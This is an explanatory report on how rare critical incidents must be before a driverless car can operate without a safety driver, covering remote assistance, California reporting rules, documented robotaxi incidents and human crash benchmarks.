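# How rare critical incidents must be before a driverless car can lose its human driver

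## What the safety driver does and what must replace them

A driverless car travels on public roads with no one on board responsible for driving it. It is driven by an *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that steer, brake and monitor the road. Companies first test the system with a *safety driver*, a trained person in the car who watches the system and can take over at once. Removing the safety driver turns a test programme into a driverless taxi or trucking service, and someone at the company or the agency that licenses it has to judge when the system is ready.

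That judgement depends on how often the system fails, and even more on how it fails. Some failures cause a crash within seconds unless a person acts, while others leave the car stopped safely at the kerb until help arrives.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Driver assistance and driverless operation can look the same from the outside. A car with driver assistance may hold its lane and speed for an hour, but a person has to watch the road the whole time, whereas in driverless operation no one does. The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sets out six levels. The right-hand column below follows *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard.

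| Level | SAE's name | What the person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drive, with help in both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Take over when prompted, to keep the trip safe |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Nothing for safety; may have to drive to reach some destinations, or the car may not go there at all |
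| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Nothing, whatever the destination |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Below Level 3, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. According to SAE's chart for the public, printed in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". The boundary also matters legally, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applies its autonomous-vehicle rules to Levels 3, 4 and 5.

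A level describes the roles that the design gives to the person and the system, and either may fall short. Under J3016, a driver who stops watching the road is negligent but is still the driver. Similarly, a developer who calls a feature Level 4 is making a claim about what it can do within its *operating domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and hours it was built for. A prototype can therefore be labelled Level 4 on its first day in traffic, and it has a safety driver because nobody yet knows whether the claim is true.

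### One journey, two incidents

Suppose a robotaxi with a safety driver is carrying a passenger when it reaches a street half closed by a burst water main. A man in ordinary clothes is waving traffic past the hole on the wrong side of the road. The system cannot establish whether it may cross the centre line, so it stops behind the last cone with its hazard lights on. The safety driver takes the wheel, steers round the hole and switches the system back on. This is a *non-critical intervention*, meaning human help that the car can wait for while stopped or driving safely. If she had needed ten minutes to decide, the passenger would have been late and the drivers behind angry, but nobody would have been in more danger.

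A little later the car is doing 50 km/h when a man carrying a mattress steps out between two parked vans. The software does not recognise the shape as a person, and the car holds its speed. The safety driver brakes and stops a few metres short of him, less than three seconds after she first saw him. This is a *critical incident*, a situation in which someone must act within seconds to prevent a likely crash, and her takeover is a *critical intervention*. (Had the system braked for him unaided, the moment would not count as a critical incident, however alarming it felt from the back seat.)

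At the end of her shift, she switches the system off and parks in the depot by hand. All three takeovers are *disengagements*, meaning switches from automated to human driving for any reason. One saved a man from serious injury and another was just to park the car, so the number of disengagements alone is a poor measure of danger.

If the car makes the same trip with nobody in the driver's seat, it stops in the same place at the water main and sends a request to an office, where an employee looks at the camera pictures and suggests a way round. This delays the car by a minute or two and costs a small amount in wages. At the parked vans, the software fails to recognise the man with the mattress. The system detects nothing wrong and sends no request, so his safety depends entirely on that same software.

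### Which jobs can leave the car

The safety driver on that trip prevented a crash and resolved a confusion. She was also ready to calm the passenger, talk to a police officer at the window, and move the car if it got stuck.

The part of the safety driver's job that moves most easily to a remote office is helping when the automated system cannot work out what to do. The industry does this through *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere sends advice while the system keeps control of the car. SAE added this term and "remote driving" to J3016 in 2021, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) ranks the addition among the more important changes in that revision. Companies described their practice in early 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him that its staff give information or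 advice, and that the truck acts on it only if the system can find a safe way to do so. Motional, a robotaxi developer, described a typical case in which a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a proposed plan, which an agent approves or replaces. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The company puts the share at about 6% now that its cars are better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

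Passengers and police need someone to talk to, but that person need not be in the car. Tesla said in a filing with California's public utilities regulator that a detected incident automatically opens a two-way call to its remote team, who can tell a passenger how to get out, just as a driver on board could. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, keeps a separate team in the United States to deal with emergency responders and the aftermath of collisions, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

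A stuck car usually needs a person on the spot. If Motional's staff cannot solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it has safely stopped and the company may send a field crew. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) write in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, a study of fleet control rooms for the research organisation MITRE, that remote centres complement local recovery teams and do not replace them. Some companies can also move a stranded car by *remote driving*, which means steering, braking or accelerating it from elsewhere. Tesla told Markey that its staff may do this as a last resort, taking control only at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo's agents can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said it had never used this tool outside training. These measures are for clearing a lane and would not help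 the man with the mattress.

The remaining task is preventing crashes, and the companies and the safety researcher Koopman, one of their more persistent critics, agree that this is not a job for remote staff. Waymo wrote to Markey that requests for assistance are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its remote staff do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. Koopman (2025) explains why in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. A person who gets a sudden call has to drop another task, take in the scene, work out the hazards and form a plan. He argues that the often-quoted ten seconds might be enough for an alert driver on an empty highway, but that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute if things are going badly wrong in front of the car, and a remote person sees and hears less. These are his estimates, not measurements,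 but the conclusion would hold even if they were much too high. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so it would travel nearly 140 metres in even the optimistic ten seconds.

A faster data link would not change this much, because the person accounts for most of the lost time. Waymo gives its typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad, and the same car moves two to four metres in that time. In the worst cases, the car never asks for help. Koopman suggests that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it was time to ask.

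So besides taking over emergency braking, the car has to detect in time that it can't handle a situation and then make a *safe stop*, one that reduces risk when it can't continue. Standards call the result a minimal risk condition. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, says this typically means pulling off to the side of the road. Aurora has made it a design requirement that the truck should stay safe if a remote specialist fails to answer for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. But a car can also get the stop badly wrong. Koopman's example is a Cruise robotaxi that had hit a woman and then, in a movement meant to make the scene safer, dragged her along underneath it without first waiting for remote help.

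Remote assistance can still be dangerous. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Koopman describes another case, in San Francisco, in which an assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with crossing traffic, but there was no serious injury. Both cases cast doubt on the companies' assurance that their systems will reject unsafe advice. Rudin and colleagues recommend that operators treat remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it adds no risk.

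Koopman would go further and call any remote activity that involves vehicle motion "driving", at least for current systems. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* treats "driver or non-driver" as the wrong question. This report follows engineering usage, in which the terms describe who controls the car but don't settle who is to blame when advice goes wrong.

### Where a supervisor can sit

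What a human supervisor can do depends on where she sits. In the driver's seat, she has the wheel and both pedals. A supervisor who sits away from the wheel, for example in the front passenger seat, is called a *safety monitor*. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its monitors sat in the front passenger seat with a finger on a kill switch, according to the news site Electrek. The switch could stop the car but not steer it round a cyclist or out of a tight space. Within a week, Futurism reported, a monitor had to get out and move to the driver's seat to free a car stuck in a car park. Tesla later moved its monitors behind the wheel, reportedly because the service had begun to use highways, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary*.

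A supervisor can also monitor the car from outside it. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026) reported that in January 2026 some Tesla cars in Austin had no monitor aboard but were followed by a car with monitors in it. A monitor in a following car sees the road from further back and can act on the car ahead only over a wireless link. This is weaker supervision than a person in the driver's seat provides, but much more than none.

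Some remote staff watch a car continuously and are supposed to step in, while others wait for requests. Waymo says that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and Tesla told Markey that its remote operators watch a queue of help requests and connect only when the software assigns them a car. Zoox fits neither category neatly, because it says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Australia's National Transport Commission defines remote driving as doing part or all of the driving task from anywhere but the driver's seat, and it counts monitoring the driving environment as an example of that task. Under that definition, a person who watches one car all day from an office, ready to brake, is driving it.

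A company can therefore take everyone out of the car without removing the safety driver. It has removed the driver only if no one, anywhere, is watching that car with the job of stepping in before a crash. If someone is, the system is still under test, and part of its good record may be due to that person.

### The argument in outline

Removing the driver depends on meeting two thresholds. The *safety threshold* is the highest rate of critical incidents at which the driver may be removed. It has to be very low because, without a driver, each critical incident is likely to become a crash. The natural comparison is the *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The *economic threshold* is the highest rate of non-critical interventions at which the service still pays. It can be much higher, because each intervention causes some delay and takes some labour, and a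 remote worker, unlike a safety driver, may be able to look after several cars.

On this view, critical incidents must first be very rare. Non-critical ones need only be cheap enough to handle, and savings on them cannot excuse missing the safety threshold. Commentators who disagree about much else accept this distinction. After reports in 2023 that Cruise's cars often needed remote help, Brad Templeton argued in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* (2023) that this was "not about safety" and did not hurt the cars' commercial prospects either. Koopman, who is much more sceptical than Templeton, also writes that a situation the car cannot handle is not necessarily a safety issue, but that the frequency of such situations matters greatly to the business.

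He also warns that if managers press engineers to reduce help requests, cars may carry on when they should have stopped and asked for help. The figure for non-critical interventions then improves, but some of the incidents it no longer counts become critical ones.

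## Sorting interventions by whether they can wait

Someone has to review a test fleet's log of takeovers and requests for help and decide which were critical. The reviewer needs a rule fixed in advance, because a reviewer who wants the driver removed can describe almost any takeover as excess caution.

### The time test

The rule compares the time left before harm with the time help would take, both measured from the moment the car first needs it. To get help, the system has to detect that it needs it, the request has to reach a person, the person has to understand the scene and decide, the answer has to travel back, and the car has to carry it out. If a crash is likely before these steps are complete, the incident is critical.

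A car that has stopped out of harm's way can usually wait for help, however long it takes, so the reviewer must ask whether the system would have made that stop unprompted. The car that met the man with the mattress had good brakes, but it would not have braked or asked for help.

Whether an intervention can wait depends on the help that will still be available once the driver has gone. Eight seconds to take over feels like plenty of time to a safety driver with her foot near the brake, but someone who gets a sudden call needs ten even on an optimistic estimate. The reviewer should therefore log such a takeover as critical unless the car would have stopped by itself.

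Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 mph, or 44 feet a second, when it cannot tell which lane is open at roadworks 300 feet ahead. A gentle stop takes about 100 feet, so the car can delay braking for roughly four and a half seconds. An answer from a remote assistant within that time would make the stop unnecessary, but is unlikely to come so quickly. The car therefore has to brake, and once it has stopped, the request can wait. If it kept its speed while waiting for an answer, it would reach the roadworks in under seven seconds, and the same request would become critical.

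### What the data link adds

The link between car and office uses up part of the available time. Waymo gives a delay of 250 milliseconds each way for its centres abroad, so a question and its answer take half a second in transit. At 30 mph, the car travels 22 feet in that time, before allowing the helper any time to think. The same calculation can be done for other companies from the answers they gave to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

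| Company | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance at 30 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | 300 ms | 13 ft |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | 500 ms | 22 ft |
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 9–12 ft |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 44 ft |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 18 ft |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 17 ft |
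| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 29 ft |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo's figures are medians, so about half of its messages take longer. The worst-case rows assume a bad link in both directions.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. It argues that every millisecond may matter when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation. That is true, but an incident in which milliseconds matter is critical by the time test, and relying on remote assistance to handle it is a more serious problem than the delay in the data link.

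For a stationary car, a larger concern is that the road may change while the assistant is deciding. If she takes ten seconds to decide that a junction is clear, her answer describes the junction as it was more than ten seconds ago, so the car has to check again before it moves. A faster link would hardly help, because most of the delay is the time she takes to decide.

### Why disengagement counts cannot serve as the critical rate

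California has published the best-known figures on takeovers. They are easy to use for ranking companies because they reduce to one number each, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group, counted 174 disengagements in about 3.35 million test miles for Waymo in the 2025 reporting year, 20 in 1.21 million for Zoox and 244 in 157,561 for Nuro, or one every 19,234 miles for Waymo, 60,682 for Zoox and 646 for Nuro. The arithmetic is right, but the counts are the group's own tally, in a release attacking Uber's plan to run robotaxis with Nuro's technology. The DMV announcement gives the total mileage but no company figures to check them against.

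One reason is that the companies count different things. The 2025 figures follow the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, which defined a disengagement more narrowly than the everyday sense of any switch to manual driving. A company had to report a switch if the technology detected its own failure, or if safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Switching to manual to park at the end of a shift did not count. Read strictly, the second condition comes close to describing a critical intervention.

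Companies did not all read the old disengagement rule strictly, and the DMV apparently did not either. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old one as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The Robot Report wrote that, for the 2023 figures, each company was left to decide what counted as a disengagement. According to Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us*, Apple once changed its practice partway through a year. It reported everything down to ordinary software warnings for the first six months, then only significant events, and its figures improved greatly.

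Templeton lists what a company may find when it replays a takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done:

- The safety driver was nervous and nothing was wrong.
- Another driver caused a tricky situation.
- The car could not make up its mind and perhaps held up traffic, without any risk to safety.
- The car was about to do something undesirable but harmless.
- The car was about to do something dangerous, such as drifting out of its lane, but nobody was there to hit.
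- The car would have hit something, with a result anywhere between a touch and a death.

Only the last of these is plainly critical. Another driver's mistake can also produce a critical incident, because the test is whether the system would have avoided the crash, regardless of who was to blame. The drift into an empty lane is harder to classify. No crash was likely at that moment, but only luck kept the lane empty, so a careful reviewer would count such events separately. Software faults also lead to interventions that may not be critical. Templeton points out that a program constantly checks itself and usually copes when a check fails, but that a test team will still prefer to hand control to the driver.

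Sorting interventions by cause does not separate those that can wait from those that cannot. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) classified California's disengagements from the testers' own descriptions, partly to test AI language models as classifiers. The most common causes included wrong predictions of what other road users would do, inaccurate object detection, planning faults, map errors and hardware faults. These categories help engineers fix the faults, but each cause can produce either kind of incident. A map that shows a lane where there is now a kerb may lead one car to stop and request help, and another to steer towards the kerb.

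The totals don't show how many disengagements were critical, so they could rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose that ten of Zoox's 20 disengagements were critical and only one of Nuro's 244 was (the ten and the one are invented). Zoox would then have had a critical intervention every 121,000 miles and Nuro one every 158,000, although Nuro's cars disengaged about 94 times as often per mile. With so few critical events, this comparison would be unreliable too.

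The figures also leave out most of Waymo's driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements under the deployment permits that cover commercial service. In February 2026 Waymo said its cars were driving more than four million miles a week across all its cities, which is more than its whole year of reported testing in California.

### What California requires now

California has since dropped the disengagement report. The DMV concluded that the report "did not provide meaningful safety insights", after commenters had complained about the burden of reporting routine events. New rules took effect on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting starts on 26 August and the first quarterly reports are due by 30 September. The reports a company must submit depend on its permit.

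| Permit | Besides crashes, miles driven and police notices of traffic violations |
| --- | --- |
| Testing with a driver | Takeovers after system failures; hard braking |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilizations; hard braking |
| Deployment | Immobilizations; takeovers after system failures, for Level 3 cars |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every takeover that responds to one, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened next, so they can't drop an event because the simulation ended safely. The new count therefore mixes takeovers that prevented a crash with takeovers that did not, as the old one did. It's also unclear whether a system has malfunctioned if it works as built but does not recognise a man carrying a mattress.

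The hard-braking report comes closer to the time test. It covers each time the system brakes at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must report the distance to what triggered the braking and the speed at which the car was closing on it. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left. For example, an object 20 metres ahead and closing at 10 metres per second is two seconds away. The company must also report when the system braked for "no recognized object".

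The braking report covers only occasions on which the system braked. A critical incident like the mattress one, in which the system does not brake, would appear among the system failures, if at all. The braking report also excludes slower streets and cars in commercial service, and none of the reports counts requests for remote assistance. A reviewer who wants the critical rate therefore still has to get it from the company's own logs, sorted event by event.

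### Requests that could wait and still led to danger

Sorting interventions only by whether they can wait works well for takeovers but less well for advice. In San Francisco in January 2024, a remote assistant's mistake sent a Waymo car through a red light. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, citing a Forbes report, adds that a moped rider crossing on green fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. A car unsure about a traffic light can stay behind the line, so the request could wait, but the assistant's wrong answer was still dangerous.

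The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the school-bus case in more detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to its preliminary findings, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then overtook the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance asking "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went past before remote assistance answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hit.

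The car was already doing the right thing when it sent that prompt. Waiting there until the bus left would have caused only a short delay. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied old information. About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, where the company requires only a local licence, but the NTSB places this one in Novi, Michigan, so a foreign licence is unlikely. A slow connection is not a promising explanation either, because the median delay is 150 milliseconds. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

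Waymo's trouble with school buses went beyond bad advice. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company told regulators on 10 December 2025 it would recall 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The January case came after that, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported another pass on 25 March. If an update lowers the software's confidence around buses, more of these decisions may reach remote workers, and the quality of their answers will matter more.

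The decision to move a car after a collision can also wait. When a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, the car stopped almost at once in its lane. An assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, and the student reported minor injuries. Whoever directs the car must be certain that nobody is under or against it, as the Cruise crash of October 2023 showed.

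### Stops that put other people at risk

A stop that is safe for the passenger can still harm other people. A car stopped across the doors of a fire station could meet the California DMV's definition of a minimal risk condition, even though it harms someone waiting for a fire engine a mile away. That harm is not a crash, so the definition of a critical incident does not cover it. But a car stopped on a railway crossing can cause a crash, so the incident is critical if help cannot clear the track before the next train arrives.

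California now collects some evidence on such stops. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The company must report how many minutes the car stood there and who moved it. It must also report whether the car was on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, or interfered with an emergency scene. A car that holds up an ambulance for three minutes and then drives on after remote advice may not meet the definition, although the form lists a remote assistant's command as one way of moving a car. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave or stay out.

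A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some of them in the way of other traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. It said that so many cars asked at once that answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion.

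Any one of those requests could wait, but it was wrong to assume that the response time would stay the same from one request to the next. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If 300 cars sent requests together and each took a minute to resolve, the last car would get its answer after about five minutes, and might have stood in a junction through several changes of traffic. A reviewer should therefore apply the time test using the response time on a bad day. The new immobilization form covers part of this problem because it includes a question on whether another of the company's cars was stuck within 50 metres at the same moment.

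### What the companies withheld, and whether a car can refuse bad advice

An outsider can't judge how often remote advice goes wrong without knowing how often remote staff give it. In February 2026, Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for that figure, as one of 14 questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to answer. In its report, his office takes the refusals as a sign that the cars may be less autonomous than the companies claim. That may be so, but a company might also withhold the figure because competitors could work out its costs from it.

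The figure matters for safety because errors scale with it. The rate at which remote assistance itself creates critical incidents equals the number of requests per mile in which a wrong answer would be dangerous, times the share that staff get wrong, times the share of those mistakes that the system fails to catch. If, for illustration, there were one such request every 1,000 miles, staff got one in 1,000 wrong, and the system caught half the mistakes, remote assistance would create a critical incident every two million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would have two a week. The real numbers may be much better or worse, and nobody outside the companies can tell.

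The companies reply that the last factor is close to zero. Waymo told Markey that its system can reject suggestions, and Zoox told him that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This argument has some merit, because the car has fresh sensor data while the assistant sees a slightly old picture. The car's ordinary collision avoidance also stays on during this kind of remote assistance, so if the assistant proposes a path and a pedestrian steps into it, the car can still brake.

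But a system can reject an answer only when it conflicts with the system's own data, and the system sends a request because those data are inconclusive. In Austin, it couldn't determine whether the bus's signals were active. As far as the NTSB's account goes, no pedestrian stood in the car's path, so the system had no firm evidence to contradict the assistant's "No". The safeguard therefore works well against advice to drive into a visible obstacle but poorly against a wrong reading of a light, a sign or a police officer's gesture. Such readings are a large part of what assistants may have to supply.

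Koopman builds his case in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants* on tasks of this kind. These include reading odd signals and hand gestures, deciding whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge, judging whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, permitting the car to enter the opposing lane, and moving it after a crash. He argues that calling this work advice hides the fact that companies hand life-and-death driving decisions to remote staff. He cares about whether the worker's decision can hurt someone, regardless of whether she has a steering wheel. He accepts that these people are not teleoperating cars through city streets, but says they "perform parts of driving tasks". He divides their work among six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer.

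He would make the manufacturer answerable when its system accepts bad advice. He also thinks a system that can't cope should hand the whole task to a qualified human driver, who has to be in the car where remote driving is not feasible. This goes further than the evidence requires, because many requests involve nothing worse than a blocked pick-up point, and we can't calculate an error rate from two documented mistakes. But the Austin case shows he is right that a remote assistant who never touches the controls can turn a safe stop into a dangerous movement. A sorting rule has to allow for that, whoever the law regards as the driver.

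### A sorting rule with three classes

The simplest fix is to ask another question about every intervention that passes the time test. The reviewer answers the questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

| Question | Class | Examples | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the system left to itself, was a crash likely before help could act? | Critical | The man with the mattress; a car stuck on rail tracks with a train due | Incidents per mile, against the safety threshold |
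| Could a wrong or late answer put someone in danger that the system would not reliably prevent? | Can wait but must be right | A stopped school bus; a doubtful traffic light; moving after a collision; a blocked fire station | Requests per mile, wrong answers and late answers |
| Neither | Can wait | A confusing pick-up point, with the car parked at the kerb | Requests and minutes of help, against the economic threshold |

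The reviewer should credit the car with a safe stop only if the system would have stopped without prompting, in a place where the car could stay. If the record does not show whether it would have done so, the incident counts as critical until a replay or better data shows otherwise.

Requests in the middle class also count towards the economic threshold, because they take up staff time. If the car acts on a wrong answer, it can create a critical incident, which belongs in the first row. The safe default for most of these requests, though not for a blocked fire station, is to stay put, so the company can require a second opinion before anyone tells the car to go. In Austin, that would have meant waiting a few more seconds behind a school bus.

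The burst water main from the first journey moves up a class under this rule. The car could wait behind the cones for hours, but the route around the hole used the oncoming lane, so the person who approved it had to judge the oncoming traffic correctly.

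## Setting the highest acceptable rate of critical incidents

From a sorted log, the reviewer can calculate the rate of critical incidents, say one every 50,000 miles, and then has to decide whether it is low enough. She can't compare it directly with a human rate, because nobody counts how often ordinary drivers nearly crash. Crashes are recorded for both people and driverless cars, so the safety threshold for critical incidents has to be derived from an acceptable crash rate.

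### Human benchmarks by severity

The table shows how far Americans drove in 2024 per crash and per vehicle involved in a crash, calculated by dividing total mileage by each count. The mileage and crash counts come from the *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The vehicle counts and an estimate that includes unreported crashes come from the National Safety Council, a non-profit.

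| Severity | Miles per crash | Miles per vehicle involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any crash, with unreported ones | 251,000 | 141,000 |
| Police-reported crash | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| Police-reported injury crash | 1.96 million | 1.07 million |
| Fatal crash | 91 million | 59 million |

A driverless fleet's crash rate should be compared with the human rate per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars and their miles, so its rate is comparable to the per-driver figure. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues complain that researchers keep comparing fleets with per-crash rates from national summaries. They all work for Waymo, and this mistake makes Waymo look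 worse, but their arithmetic is right.

Brad Templeton's round figures mix two units, miles per crash and miles per crashed vehicle. He wrote in Forbes in January 2026, as quoted in the forum post *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, that people have a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles and a minor one about every 150,000. The first figure is close to the official miles per crash, while the second matches the miles per crashed vehicle once unreported crashes are included. Counted per vehicle, the figures would be about 300,000 and 140,000. Anyone who sets a fleet's target at 500,000 miles as "human level" is therefore asking it to perform well above the average driver.

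The next class down is any contact at all, including scrapes that nobody would report. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes an estimate of how often human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco crash, based on one study of 1,149 vehicles over more than five million miles and another of 89 vehicles over about half a million. Combined, the studies gave a rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or one per 85,027 miles counting only impacts at 5 mph or more, which the researchers took to carry a meaningful risk of injury. According to the paper, some of the assumptions used to merge the studies were not conservative, so the estimate may overstate the human crash rate.

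Under-reporting distorts the counts for less severe classes of crash most. Waymo cites NHTSA's estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so correcting the police count means dividing it by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. For property-damage crashes, Waymo gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Robotaxi companies, however, have had to report even very minor contacts. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 reports of crashes involving Level 4 cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person might have called the police about 22% of them. Comparing all 736 crashes, rather than that 22%, with police-reported human crashes would make the robotaxis' crash rate look more than four times as high.

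Deaths rarely go unrecorded, so the fatal crash rate is the most reliable benchmark. It also takes the longest to test against, because a fleet must drive so many miles before the comparison is meaningful.

### Matching the roads, the speeds and the cars

National averages include old cars and driving on rural roads and freeways, where a robotaxi may never go. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists driving environment, vehicle age and differing definitions of a crash as reasons national rates are often poor comparisons.

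Location makes the largest difference. Teoh and colleagues calculated human rates for the urban areas where Waymo operated, leaving out freeways. They found 4.06 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles, and 1.49 in injury crashes, or one per 671,000. Waymo's own benchmark for injury crashes, also without freeways, is 3.77 per million miles, about two and a half times as high. The gap varies greatly between cities:

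| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 |

In Phoenix, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would account for the whole difference, since 1.33 divided by 0.68 is 1.96. In San Francisco, it raises the rate only from 1.27 to 1.87. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. Scanlon and colleagues report that this put the San Francisco benchmark over 30% above the county rate after commercial service began. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including the suburbs. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but the company benefits from a high benchmark. A reviewer should calculate the threshold with both benchmarks and be uneasy if the fleet passes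 only with the higher one.

Speed limits are harder to match. Of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept for comparison, nearly half of Waymo's happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers'. They couldn't correct for this difference because they didn't have mileage by speed limit. It could make Waymo look either safer or less safe than it is relative to human drivers, because slow city streets have more junctions and pedestrians, but impacts there do less harm.

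Vehicle age also affects the benchmark. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with a population that includes cars more than 20 years old. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison in which Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of human-driven cars in general and 90% below those of the latest models. This implies that the latest models had about 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. The same calculation for property damage gives about 14%. A benchmark that covers cars of every age is therefore somewhat lenient, though the error is small compared with the fivefold disagreement over San Francisco.

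The benchmark also changes from year to year. NHTSA's early estimate for 2025, reported in CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, is 36,640 deaths, about 6.7% fewer than in 2024. A company that sets its target now and removes the driver three years later should check the target again.

### From crashes to interventions

When the safety driver leaves, the crashes that happened in spite of her will go on happening. Some of the crashes she prevented will now happen as well. In symbols, the expected crash rate is

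**crash rate without the driver = crash rate with the driver + (critical intervention rate × share of those interventions that would have ended in a crash)**

The reviewer puts the target on the left-hand side and solves for the intervention rate:

**highest acceptable critical intervention rate = (target crash rate − crash rate with the driver) ÷ share that would have ended in a crash**

For example, the target might be one police-reportable crash per million miles, about a third of the national per-vehicle average. If one in five critical interventions prevented such a crash, and the fleet had no crashes under supervision, the limit on critical interventions is one per million miles divided by 0.2. That is five per million miles, or one per 200,000 miles.

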